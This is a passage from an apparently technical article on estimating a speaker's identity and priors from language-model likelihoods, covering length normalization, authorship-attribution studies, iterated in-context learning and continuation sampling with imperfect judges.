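Researchers often divide a log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which is called *length normalization*. In the example, this turns −120, −118 and −121 into −3, −2.95 and −3.025. Using these averages in the last two steps gives 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10, which are almost the same as the priors. The most probable candidate changes from B to A.

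Dividing a log-likelihood by *n* is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/*n*. All 40 tokens together then count as much as one typical token, and this doesn't increase as the text gets longer, though a posterior should depend on the total evidence. If the text ran to 400 tokens with the same average gaps, B would lead A by 20 nats, and the correct odds for B over A would be about 240 million to one. The averaged calculation would still give A a probability of 59%.

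Summing log-probabilities over a text can give a very different result from averaging them per token. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, scored a film review of more than 300 words under two candidate authors and got total log-likelihoods of −964.51 and −958.41. If the priors are equal, the gap of 6.1 nats gives the higher-scoring author odds of about 446 to one, or a probability of 99.8%. Averaging the gap over the review's roughly 400 tokens would reduce that probability to 50.4%.

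Averaging doesn't change how candidates rank for one text if they have equal priors, because it divides every score by the same number. It also helps when comparing different texts, since a long text has a lower total score than a short one whoever wrote it, but neither the ranking nor the comparison produces a posterior.

A better argument for shrinking the scores is that a model's mistakes about a persona tend to repeat. If its version of the lawyer never uses contractions, every contraction in a long message lowers the lawyer's score, and the full sum counts the same mistake each time as if it were new evidence. An exponent below 1 would reduce this overconfidence, but the experimenter should fit it on texts whose authors are known. The best exponent would equal 1/*n* only by coincidence, because the length of a text doesn't determine how wrong the model is about the persona.

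### Scoring the description instead of the text

The experimenter can also score a candidate's description given the text, by following the text with "This was written by" and adding up the log-probabilities of the words "a lawyer". This seems to give the posterior directly, without needing a prior. When each candidate's description is a single token, the score is the label probability from the previous section.

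The score of a longer description depends on its wording as well as on the person it describes. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so "a lawyer who works in shipping" can't score higher than "a lawyer", even if the message is all about ships. Common wordings also tend to score higher than rare ones, so "a lawyer" will usually score higher than "a legal practitioner" for the same person. Averaging over tokens replaces the length bias with another, since a long surname that follows almost automatically from the first name adds several high-probability tokens and raises the average.

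A better correction is to measure how probable the description was without the text and subtract that. By Bayes' rule, for a text *x* and a description *d*,

$$\log p(d \mid x) - \log p(d) = \log p(x \mid d) - \log p(x)$$

The left side is how much the text raises the probability of the description. The right side is how much the description raises the probability of the text. For two descriptions of the same text, $\log p(x)$ cancels:

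$$\log \frac{p(d_1 \mid x)}{p(d_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(d_1)}{p(d_2)} = \log \frac{p(x \mid d_1)}{p(x \mid d_2)}$$

An experimenter can read every term in this equation from the model, so comparing the two sides tests the model's coherence even when nobody knows who wrote the text. For example, the message "I shall be late" was 12 times as probable under the lawyer as under the teenager. Without the message, the model might give "a lawyer" a probability of 0.2% and "a teenager" 0.6%, and after it, 2% and 1%. The uncorrected reverse score would then favor the lawyer by two to one. Since the odds without the message were three to one against the lawyer, the message shifted them by a factor of six. The forward direction gave a factor of 12, so the two directions differ by a factor of two.

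Some of that disagreement could come from the format. In the training data, a name before a text is often a byline, while a name after it may be a signature or the source of a quotation, and these appear in different kinds of documents. Nothing in next-token training forces the two orders to agree. It would make sense to try several wordings for each order, and to call the model incoherent only if the results differ more between orders than between wordings.

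The two directions are easy to confuse, even when describing one's own method. Hu and colleagues compute the probability of a new text given an author's earlier writing, but at one point describe it as the probability that this author wrote the new text. The difference matters a great deal in a criminal investigation. If the prior probability that a suspect wrote a text is one in a million, and the text is 446 times as probable under the suspect as under everyone else, the posterior probability is still below 0.05%.

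### Why the effect of a description fades

A description of the speaker affects the probability of a text's first few words much more than that of later ones. An appendix to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* shows this for three characters: a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars as each character. The researcher ran the model over each answer twice, once with the original role prompt and once with "You are a helpful assistant", and recorded its log-loss, or *surprise*, at each token.

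Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the generic prompt as under the role prompt, but by the 80th token the ratio was smaller. Each average includes all the tokens up to that point, including the early ones where the difference was large, so the gap on the later tokens alone must have been smaller than the averages suggest.

The surprise at the first token, 15 to 22 nats under both prompts, looks too high. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so picking the first token uniformly at random would give a surprise of only 11.8 nats. A model's average surprise should be no higher than that when it rereads its own output under the prompt that produced it. The formatting may have differed between the two runs. If the error was about equally large under both prompts, it pulled the early ratio toward one, so the real fading would have been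 stronger than reported.

The fading makes sense because the model also reads the text. "Arr, me hearties" already strongly suggests that a pirate is speaking, so after those words both prompts lead to similar predictions for the next word. In an interpretation the appendix calls speculative, the model is updating from the Assistant toward the character, as in the mixture formula. But a simpler process could produce the same curve. If a text has already used "ye" three times, a model can raise the probability of "ye" without inferring anything about the speaker.

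In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they gave the model a writing sample instead of a description. On Reddit posts, the sample improved predictions most on the first few tokens, and the benefit then leveled off.

The evidence from the early tokens remains in the total even as the gap fades. Suppose the gap averages 1.5 nats per token over the first 20 tokens and 0.5 over the first 80. The total grows from 30 nats to 40, but the average falls by two-thirds. This is another reason not to put averages into Bayes' rule, since they would make the longer text count as weaker evidence about its speaker.

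If the mixture formula is right, there is also a limit on how much evidence a description can ever yield. Hu and colleagues write out the relevant equation for writing samples. With *u* for the new text and $t(a_i)$ for a sample by author $a_i$, it is

$$P(u \mid t(a_i)) = \sum_j P(u \mid a_j)\,P(a_j \mid t(a_i))$$

The sample leaves some doubt about who wrote it, so the score for one author is a mixture of several authors' likelihoods. Hu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the sample identifies its author with certainty. One film review can't identify its author that well, and a description like "a lawyer" is much vaguer.

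Suppose a model told "a lawyer wrote this" still gives a 1% probability that the teenager wrote it, and vice versa. Then the message's probability under the lawyer's description can't fall below 1% of what the teenager alone would give it, however long and teenage the message is. The measured odds therefore can't exceed 99 to one, even if the correct odds are in the millions. A firm instruction such as "You are a pirate captain" probably leaves much less doubt, so its limit is much higher.

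Likelihood scoring can therefore be overconfident on long texts because the model repeats its mistakes about a persona, or underconfident because the model adjusts to the text. An experimenter could prevent the adjustment by scoring each sentence separately, with the description before each one, but this treats the sentences as independent and gives the repeated mistakes more weight.

### Keeping a chatbot in character

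One early use of likelihood scoring was to choose what a chatbot would say. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, worked with three chatbots that were supposed to play personas described in a few sentences, such as someone who owns a house in Florida and likes American sports. They first showed that the chatbots did this badly. In each of 542 test dialogues, a chatbot ranked 31 possible replies by the probability it gave them. One was the reply a person had given, ten others agreed with the persona, ten were neutral, and ten contradicted it.

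Choosing at random would pick a contradictory reply 32% of the time. The chatbots picked one 42% to 47% of the time.

In one example, the persona was a blonde girl with short hair. The correct reply described her hair as short and blonde, while a contradictory reply asked about the other person's hair color, then said "Mine is brown". The model gave "blonde" a probability of 0.2% in the first reply and "brown" 5.8% in the second. Kim and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the models behave more like ordinary language models than like models playing a persona. But "brown" is easy to predict after a question about hair color, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that question from the effect of the persona. Scoring the same reply under different personas would separate them.

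Their solution does exactly this. They add an "imaginary listener", a running posterior over three personas: the chatbot's own and two *distractors*, which come from other dialogues. The three start with equal probabilities. For each possible next token *u*, the listener multiplies the probability of each persona *i* by the probability that this persona would produce the token, raised to a power β, and rescales:

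$$L(i \mid u) \propto p(i)\; S(u \mid i)^{\beta}$$

Here *S* is the original chatbot's forecast when given persona *i*. The chatbot then scores each token by multiplying its ordinary probability by the listener's probability for the correct persona raised to another power, α. A token scores well if it is a natural thing to say and helps the listener identify the speaker. After each token, the listener's posterior becomes the prior for the next one.

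For Blender, the strongest of the three chatbots, this reduced contradictory choices from 42.4% to 30.6% when the distractors were random. Adding a separate component trained to choose useful distractors reduced them to 19.6%. The chatbot itself had no further training, so its probabilities must already have contained information about the persona that ranking replies by probability didn't reveal. The 11-point difference between random and well-chosen distractors also shows how much the result depends on the candidate set.

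The gains were smaller in ordinary use. For one of the other chatbots, judges rated 250 replies on a scale from −1 (contradicts the persona) to 1 (consistent with it), and the average rose from 0.53 to 0.61. Setting α too high also made replies incoherent. For example, a chatbot whose persona kept cats and liked building houses talked about construction workers who earn five cats.

Setting the power β to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 1/*n* gives the average over *n* tokens, as in length normalization. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell when β was large and recommend values of 1 or below. They explain that a large β lets the current token override what came before. But their formula gives every token the same power, so the problem seems to be that a large β makes the listener too certain too early.

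### Identifying an author from one sample

Hu and colleagues applied the method to real authors. Each test had ten candidates, drawn at random from a collection of film reviews by 62 people or from a large collection of blog posts. They gave the model one sample of a candidate's writing, then the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:", then the text to be identified. They scored the text once for each candidate and chose the candidate with the highest log-likelihood. Equal priors were correct because the test author was equally likely to be any of the ten.

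In 100 tests on each collection, Llama-3-70B was right 85% of the time on the reviews and 82% on the blogs, with standard errors of about 4 points. Random guessing among the ten candidates would be right 10% of the time. With 50 candidates, accuracy on the reviews was still 76%.

Without the sentence between the two texts, accuracy on the reviews fell from 85% to 70%. More elaborate instructions, such as telling the model to focus on grammar or disregard the topic, gave 83% to 87%, which is too close to 85% to show any difference.

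They also compared scoring with asking the model to name the author. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the chat-trained version, was right on 79% of the reviews with scoring and 31% with asking. On the blogs, the figures were 79% and 22%. Some of this gap may come from the format, because asking requires all ten samples in one long prompt, while scoring handles them one at a time. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones are much better at naming authors when asked.

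Training a model for chat made its scores less accurate. Hu and colleagues compared four Llama base models with their chat-trained versions on both collections, and the base model was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 16 points. We would expect this if post-training shifts a model's probabilities away from predicting how people write and toward how the Assistant talks. This is a good reason to use base models for likelihood scoring where possible.

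Accuracy only shows whether the right author ranked first. Hu and colleagues don't report whether attributions with a posterior of 99% were correct 99% of the time, so the experiment supports the ranking much more strongly than the probabilities. This omission is serious for forensic use because, as Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, American federal courts consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

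### Separating style from subject

A reviewer who likes horror films will probably review more of them, so a model can match two reviews by subject alone. Subject is good evidence for a posterior over speakers, but it is a confound when the experiment is meant to test whether the model recognizes a style.

Miralles-González and colleagues try to remove the effect of topic by giving the model the text's content in advance. They first have a model rewrite both the sample and the target text in a neutral style. A second model then receives the neutral version of the sample, the sample itself, and the neutral version of the target. The score is the average log-probability this model assigns to the target's actual words. If the neutral version of the sample is "The film was disappointing" and the original is "ugh, what a letdown", the pair gives the model some evidence of how the author would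 word the next neutral passage. In terms of Bayes' rule, the score estimates how probable the wording is given the author and the content, but leaves out how probable the author is to write about that content.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method identified the right author for 71%, 70% and 89% of the texts in three collections of fiction. The best competing method, a model trained to recognize authors, identified 57%, 63% and 76%. Larger Llama models did better on the fiction but not on a collection of company emails, where every size scored between 21% and 24%. Miralles-González and colleagues think the email data may be too noisy.

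The method also allows for the possibility that the true author isn't on the list. The model scores the target text with each candidate's sample, and the program rescales these scores by their mean and standard deviation. If the best candidate's score doesn't stand out enough, the program returns "none of them", an answer that a posterior over a closed list can't give. This approach was right 76% of the time on one of the fiction collections, compared with 61% for the best competing method.

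A related task is to decide whether two texts have the same author. This requires comparing scores for different targets, some of which are easier to predict than others. Subtracting the score the target gets with no sample helps, but a sample mostly improves predictions of the first few tokens, so short texts still look like better matches. Subtracting a benchmark based on ten other texts from the same collection works better. It raised the average *F1* score, which balances missed matches against false ones, from 70% to 75% for a 24-billion-parameter model. However, ten comparable texts may not be available, for example when the target is a single anonymous letter.

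The neutral versions don't seem to remove the subject completely. On one set of Reddit posts, the same model scored 84% on ordinary pairs of paragraphs and 69% on the hardest task, where the paragraphs shared a topic whether or not they had the same author. Other differences between the tasks could partly explain the drop, but a sample on the same subject presumably still helps the model guess vocabulary that the neutral version left out. The 69% score still beat every competing method, so the model must be picking up some style.

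### Recovering a persona from yes-or-no answers

The text doesn't need to have any style. Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a string of yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions could reveal a persona. They gave a model a system prompt with a persona that gives either good or dangerous advice on a single subject, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model had answered some questions about that subject, they asked it nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

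The log-odds differed between the two personas enough to help tell them apart. Even small differences add up over many answers. If one persona says "Yes" 60% of the time and the other 50%, a single "Yes" multiplies the odds in favor of the first by only 1.2, but 20 independent "Yes" answers multiply them by about 38.

The second half of the experiment tested whether the model itself could use this evidence. For each persona, the researchers took the questions that best separated the two personas, paired each question with the answer that was relatively more likely under that persona, and put the list into a new conversation with no system prompt describing the persona. They then measured how the list changed the probability of good and dangerous advice that the model had written earlier. Because the pieces of advice differed in length, they averaged the log-probabilities over tokens. Averaging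 is reasonable for an index of this kind, but it doesn't give the probability of either persona. As a control, they used the same questions in the same order with random answers.

Answers from the dangerous persona usually made dangerous advice more probable than random answers did. In a longer summary of the study, Radmard (2025) reports this effect for every subject with Mistral Small 24B. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent, and its financial advice hardly changed whichever answers it was given. Radmard gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much the model inferred. The questions were the same in every condition and no training took place, so a hidden association learned between the questions and bad advice cannot explain the effects.

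One result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They repeated the first half with Mistral but removed the system prompt before asking the nonsense questions, so the model saw the dangerous advice it had given but not the instruction to give it. The resulting answers made dangerous advice *less* probable in the new conversation. Radmard suggests that the model had become defensive after seeing bad advice it couldn't explain. If so, the answers did carry information about a persona, but one that wasn't on the researchers' list.

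## What does a model assume about the speaker before it has evidence?

Likelihood scoring measures how much better one candidate explains a text than another, but calculating a posterior also requires a prior. The message "I shall be late" is 12 times as probable from the lawyer as from the teenager. The posterior probability that the lawyer wrote it is 80% if the teenager sends three messages for every one the lawyer sends, and 11% if the teenager sends 99.

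*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) suggests thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. If the lawyer's prior is 1%, a message has to be 99 times as probable under the lawyer as under the other candidates to reach even odds. A few hundred words can easily provide that much evidence, so the prior matters most for short texts and for candidates who write alike.

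### Why counting the training data isn't enough

The obvious prior is each persona's share of the training data, which can be counted in messages or in words. Suppose a lawyer writes 25% of the messages, averaging 60 words each, and a teenager writes the rest, averaging 10. The lawyer then writes 67% of the words. The right prior for the lawyer is 25% when the model reads a message from its beginning, and 67% when it reads a passage cut from a random point in the collection.

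Even the right count can differ from the weight a prompted model gives a speaker. Everything in the context apart from the text itself, such as the question and the chat format, is already evidence about the speaker. An experimenter can therefore measure only p(k | context), not a prior free of all context. Post-training also changes these weights. According to the persona selection model, it moves probability toward the Assistant even though the pre-training data stays the same.

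Counting a person's own words also misses what other people write about them. Rauno Arike was surprised at how readily Claude Opus 4.7 named him, since he thought Järviniemi had written about twice as much on LessWrong. Järviniemi also had the impression that Arike was more salient to the model. This evidence is anecdotal, since Arike was only estimating how much each of them had written.

### Measuring the prior directly

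The simplest method is to give a base model only the marker that opens a document, sample many documents, and classify their authors. Many documents open with a menu or a headline, so the samples reflect document formats as much as authors. A chat model's prompt format already specifies that the Assistant speaks next, so sampling from an empty conversation mostly measures the Assistant.

Another option is to prompt the model with a phrase such as "The following message was written by" and read the probability of each candidate's name. This phrase isn't quite neutral, because documents name journalists as authors much more often than they name teenagers texting their friends.

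Asking a chat model to name a typical author distorts the measurement in a different way, because a good answer is a representative example, not necessarily the most common case. The model may also give its best answer every time, and the experimenter would then learn nothing about the other candidates.

Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 the sentence "This topic came up in a discussion with my mother last week" and told it that it had to guess the author. When it named someone, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander, though Järviniemi gives no counts. Millions of people could have written that sentence, so the answer must come mainly from what the model assumed beforehand. Järviniemi takes it as a sign of a high prior for writers in or near the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong.

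That is a reasonable reading, but the prompt also announced an experiment on identifying its author, which points to the same community. The correct posterior for such a bland sentence would also put nearly all its probability on people the model can't name because it has learned nothing about them. Alexander could therefore be the top answer with a prior of a fraction of a percent. Repeating the test with other bland sentences and a plain "Who wrote this?" would show how much of the effect comes from the prompt.

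An experimenter could also prompt the model for its prior in numbers, but its predictions may not reflect that prior. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to supply priors for statistical analysis, includes a way to check this. It fits a simple predictive model to the language model's predictions on examples in a prompt. The experimenter can then compare the prior implied by the fitted parameters with the stated one.

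### Inferring the prior from the answers

Bayes' rule also works backward, since dividing the posterior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the prior odds. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, build a method on this. For each prompt *i*, they take the log-odds $y_i$ that the model gives one answer over a reference answer, and assume that

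$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \text{noise}$$

Here *u* is the prior log-odds, which all the prompts share, and $\delta_i$ is the evidence in prompt *i*. They claim only that this equation summarizes the model's answers, not that the model itself does Bayesian inference.

Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that should contain no evidence, so that $\delta_i$ is zero, in both of their experiments on language models. The first experiment used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. They gave three small models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) random strings of letters and asked for the shift. No answer from 0 to 25 was better than any other, yet all three models clearly favored some answers. The Gemma models favored small shifts, and the 4B model strongly favored a single one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this could reflect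 the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama spread its probability more widely.

The second experiment used BBQ, a social bias benchmark made up of questions about people. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, in six categories such as age and religion. They sorted the possible answers into those that fit a stereotype, those that go against it, and "unknown".

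BBQ's usual score combines how often a model guesses with the direction of its guesses, and the inferred priors separate the two. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion. On disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown", and the rest leaned toward the stereotype.

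These are priors over answers, not speakers, even when the questions concern people. When $\delta_i$ is zero, the fitted *u* is the average of the log-odds, pulled slightly toward zero, so it includes any preference for the answer's wording, such as a tendency to write small numbers. An interval around an average narrows as prompts are added, even if the answers vary a lot from one prompt to the next. The narrow uncertainty intervals that Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the data identify the priors well therefore don't show that the same prior produced the answers to every prompt.

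Applying the method to speakers would require $\delta_i$, because almost any text is some evidence about its writer. Likelihood scoring can supply $\delta_i$. In the earlier example of scoring in both directions, the model favored "a lawyer" by two to one after reading the message, and the likelihood ratio was 12, so the implied prior odds are one to six. Measured directly, without the message, the odds were one to three. Repeating the calculation with many messages would show whether the implied priors agree. If they don't, no single prior explains the model's answers.

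### Iterated in-context learning

Another method doesn't need any likelihoods. It comes from psychology, where researchers use *iterated learning*, a chain in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's data, to estimate people's priors. For speakers, *iterated in-context learning* would work like this:

1. Show the model a short text and have it guess which candidate wrote it.
2. In a new conversation, have it write a text as that candidate.
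3. Show it the new text in another new conversation, and have it guess again.

The experimenter runs many such chains for many rounds and counts the speakers named in the final round. If each guess is a sample from the posterior and each text is a sample from the likelihood, the proportion of each speaker approaches its prior probability.

To see why, suppose that the lawyer's prior is 25%, and that 90% of the lawyer's messages and 10% of the teenager's are formal. If 250 of 1,000 chains are at the lawyer, those chains produce 225 formal messages and 25 casual ones, while the 750 at the teenager produce 75 formal and 675 casual. By Bayes' rule, a formal message has a 75% chance of coming from the lawyer, so the 300 formal messages lead to 225 guesses of "lawyer" on average. A casual message has a 3.6% chance, so the 700 casual messages lead to 25 more, which brings the total back to 250.

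In general, if the speakers in one round follow the prior, the share of speaker *k* in the next round is

$$\sum_x p(k \mid x) \sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j) = \sum_x p(k \mid x)\,p(x) = p(k)$$

Chains that start elsewhere move toward the same distribution, because the first text directly affects only the first guess, while the prior affects every guess. If all the chains start at the lawyer, the lawyer's share falls to 68% after one round, 49% after two and 30% after five. Griffiths and Kalish proved this convergence for any set of hypotheses, as long as a chain can get from any hypothesis to any other.

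### What breaks the chain

The result changes if the model doesn't sample in the right way. This table uses the same example, with a true prior of 25%.

| How the model guesses and writes | Lawyer's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 25% |
| Samples from a posterior sharpened by a temperature of 0.5 | 32% |
| Always names the more probable speaker | 50% |
| Samples from the posterior, but writes only formal messages as the lawyer and only casual ones as the teenager | 12.5% |

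A model that always names the more probable speaker answers "lawyer" for every formal message and "teenager" for every casual one. It does this with any prior on the lawyer between 10% and 90%, so all those priors lead to a 50% share for the lawyer. With a prior below 10%, it never names the lawyer, and the share falls to zero. Griffiths and Kalish also found, in an example with two languages, that a wide range of priors led to the same end state. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) showed that transmission from learner to learner can magnify weak biases, as happens here when a speaker with a 9% prior disappears.

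This is a serious problem for chains about speakers, because a chat model asked who wrote something will often give its best guess instead of a sample. A base model that continues "This was written by" at temperature 1 should come closer to sampling. The risk in the last row of the table would remain, though, since a model may exaggerate a persona when it writes but assume a milder version when it reads.

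Chains can also get stuck. If 99.9% of the lawyer's messages and 0.1% of the teenager's were formal, about 95% of chains that started at the lawyer would still be there after 12 rounds. A page of text can easily identify its writer that clearly, so the texts in the chain have to be short.

### The experiments so far

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran iterated in-context learning on GPT-4, with 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 predicted again. They did the same for five other quantities, including film grosses, baking times and the reigns of Pharaohs. In the charts for all six, the most common value looks close to the one from earlier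 experiments on people.

Chains on three future events gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

None of these quantities is a speaker. Zhu and Griffiths also generated the data for each new round with a formula they chose, instead of having GPT-4 write it. This removes the risk of caricature, but the chain recovers GPT-4's prior only if GPT-4's assumptions match those built into the formula.

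In a task on cause and effect, GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. Zhu and Griffiths used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. The predictions were only a little better than those from a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes on, the recovered prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger typical error (0.27, against 0.26).

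Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips were heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. A program then used that prediction to generate the next 10 flips. After 12 rounds, most chains of predictions were near all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a prior that favors extreme proportions, which earlier studies had also found in people.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. A model with no prior would just scale up the count it is given, predicting 30 heads in 100 after 3 in 10. The number of heads in each chain would then drift at random from round to round until it reached 0 or 10, where it would stay. The share of chains ending at all heads would equal the share of heads at the start.

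They therefore propose starting chains from different values and comparing where the chains end. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coin flips, and its results closely matched the scaling-up explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and none of those distributions was concentrated at both extremes. All the models they tested passed on life expectancy. They didn't run this test on the original GPT-4, so its coin-flip result could be a prior or an artifact.

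Failing the test is good evidence that a chain hasn't recovered a prior, but a chain can pass without recovering one. GPT-4o's chains ended near all heads from every start, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, and Cui and Yu don't believe that it expects every coin to land heads. The model that always names the more probable speaker would also pass, since its chains reach 50% from any start. Comparing its answers to new texts with the answers that prior predicts would reveal the problem. With a prior of 50%, a model that samples its answers should name the lawyer for 90% of formal messages, but this one would name the lawyer for all of them.

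## What do repeated continuations of the same text reveal?

Iterated learning changes the text in every round. Continuation sampling keeps it fixed and looks at how the model's continuations differ.

Shanahan and colleagues explain the idea with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, such as a violin. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a cello instead, which fits the answers just as well. The researchers argue that this couldn't happen if the chatbot had picked an object at the start. It was only producing answers consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer narrowed the set of objects it could still name.

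They think a chatbot's character works like the object in the game, but they don't claim that the model represents either internally. They don't report how often the object changes. As an exception, they mention that a chatbot could fix an object by writing it down, either in a hidden monologue or in code in its visible reply. This exception matters more now than in 2023, because many models write hidden reasoning before they answer. If the note "violin" stays in the context, every regenerated reply should name the violin.

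If a model is asked to think of an object and answer questions about it, regenerating its final reply may produce a different object. One such change is weak evidence that the model didn't favor an object from the start. Even if its activations after the opening request favored a violin strongly enough that it would name it 90% of the time, about one regenerated reply in ten would name something else. 50 replies that all name the violin wouldn't show that the model favored it from the start either, because the earlier answers may have ruled out everything else. It would be more informative to ask for the object after each question, regenerate the reply many times, and count how often the model names each object.

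### From one regeneration to a count

To apply this to speakers, an experimenter does the following:

1. Generate *N* continuations, each in a separate run that starts from the original text.
2. Have a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) assign each continuation to a persona on the candidate list, to "someone else", or to "can't tell".
3. Divide each persona's count by *N*.
4. Attach a standard error, which for a share *p* is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$.

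These shares should estimate the posterior because the mixture formula holds for whole continuations as well as single tokens. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that sampling from such a mixture is equivalent to drawing a speaker and then drawing what that speaker says. Each continuation of a text *x* therefore has a probability of p(k | x) of coming from persona *k*. If the judge always recognizes the speaker and $n_k$ is the number of continuations assigned to *k*, the expected share is

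$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n_k}{N}\right] = p(k \mid x)$$

With the 80-20 posterior for "I shall be late", 100 continuations should include about 80 by the lawyer, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

The speaker doesn't have to be fixed before the model starts writing, since a later word such as "cuz" can still determine who is speaking. Kang and colleagues add that two runs from the same short description can produce incompatible people, for example one with children and one without. They don't regard this as an error, since a short description fits many people and the two runs produced different ones. But the new details exist only in the text of each run, so to keep talking to the same person, an experimenter has to include them in the next prompt.

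A small sample of continuations gives only a rough estimate of each speaker's share. For a true share of 80%, the standard error is 14 percentage points with 8 continuations, 6 with 50, and 2 with 400. Rare speakers are also easy to miss, since one who never appears in 50 continuations could still have a share of almost 6%. Kang and colleagues generate only 8 continuations per context, but they average over about 1,000 contexts in most of their datasets. This is enough to compare models, but not to estimate the speakers' shares for any one text.

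Estimates from small samples can also look overconfident. If a model gives an answer 95% of the time, all ten samples will contain it in about 60% of experiments, and the experimenter will record 100%. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) used ten samples to estimate how likely models were to take different actions. Compared with the probabilities the models stated, these estimates were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini but more overconfident for GPT-5.4-nano. The sample size was the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference.

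### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes don't average out. Suppose the lawyer's true share of the continuations is 80% and the teenager's is 20%. If the judge recognizes each of them 90% of the time, the lawyer's expected measured share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. More continuations will tend to bring the measured share closer to 74% rather than the true 80%. An experimenter who knows the error rates can recover the true share by reversing the calculation, since (0.74 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) is 80%.

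With more personas, the errors can be much larger. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), language models played 43 assigned personas, and a classifier used word and character patterns to identify the persona behind each text. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. That is good evidence that the models expressed their personas, which was the purpose of the test, but the classifier would be far too inaccurate for labeling sampled continuations. If its errors were spread evenly over the other 42 personas, a persona with a true share of 50% would appear to have about 17%.

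A language model would probably be a better judge than a classifier that counts words. Either way, the experimenter should first test the judge on texts whose personas are known. Texts written on instruction may exaggerate their personas, so the judge will probably do worse on ordinary continuations than on the test.

A judge can also sort texts by the wrong feature. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that varied traits of the supposed author, such as education, ethnicity and gender. Hamilton used a topic model, which groups texts that share vocabulary, to detect the authors implied by the stories. The topic model found more topics in the stories from GPT-3.5-turbo, the newest of the three, than in those from the older models. After reading the stories, Hamilton concluded that GPT-3.5-turbo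 had a narrower range of implied authors than the older models, even though counting topics as authors would suggest it had the widest. Its stories were so repetitive that the topic model could easily group them, with names such as Amara and Rachel recurring whoever the author was supposed to be, while most of the older models' stories fitted no coherent topic.

### Continuations that don't identify anyone

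Many continuations would be natural for several of the candidate speakers. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared each character's decisions with the same model's decisions without the persona. In three out of four cases, the model's default choice was one the persona would accept. A judge who saw only those choices couldn't tell whether the model was playing the character.

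Dropping the unclear cases inflates the share of speakers who are easy to recognize. Suppose the judge can recognize the teenager by spelling in 90% of the teenager's continuations, but can recognize the lawyer in only 30% of the lawyer's. Out of 100 continuations, the judge will identify 24 of the lawyer's 80 and 18 of the teenager's 20. The lawyer's share of the identified continuations is then 57% instead of 80%.

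This problem comes up whenever someone sorts generated text by content. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a language model labeled the main idea in metaphors from 15 models. It couldn't classify 20% of the metaphors written from a plain prompt, or 39–45% of those written from prompts that asked for something more original. The most common idea's share of all responses fell from 39% to 18–20% with the second kind of prompt, but its share of classifiable responses fell only from 48% to 34–35%, so much of the apparent gain in variety came from the increase in unclassifiable text.

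Some responses also contain more than one answer. Of 750 responses giving metaphors about time, 132 listed several metaphors, and nearly all of these came from five of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety with an *effective number*, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. The effective number was 6.2 with the lists and 1.9 without them. A continuation that turns into a dialogue poses the same problem, so the experimenter should decide beforehand which speaker to count.

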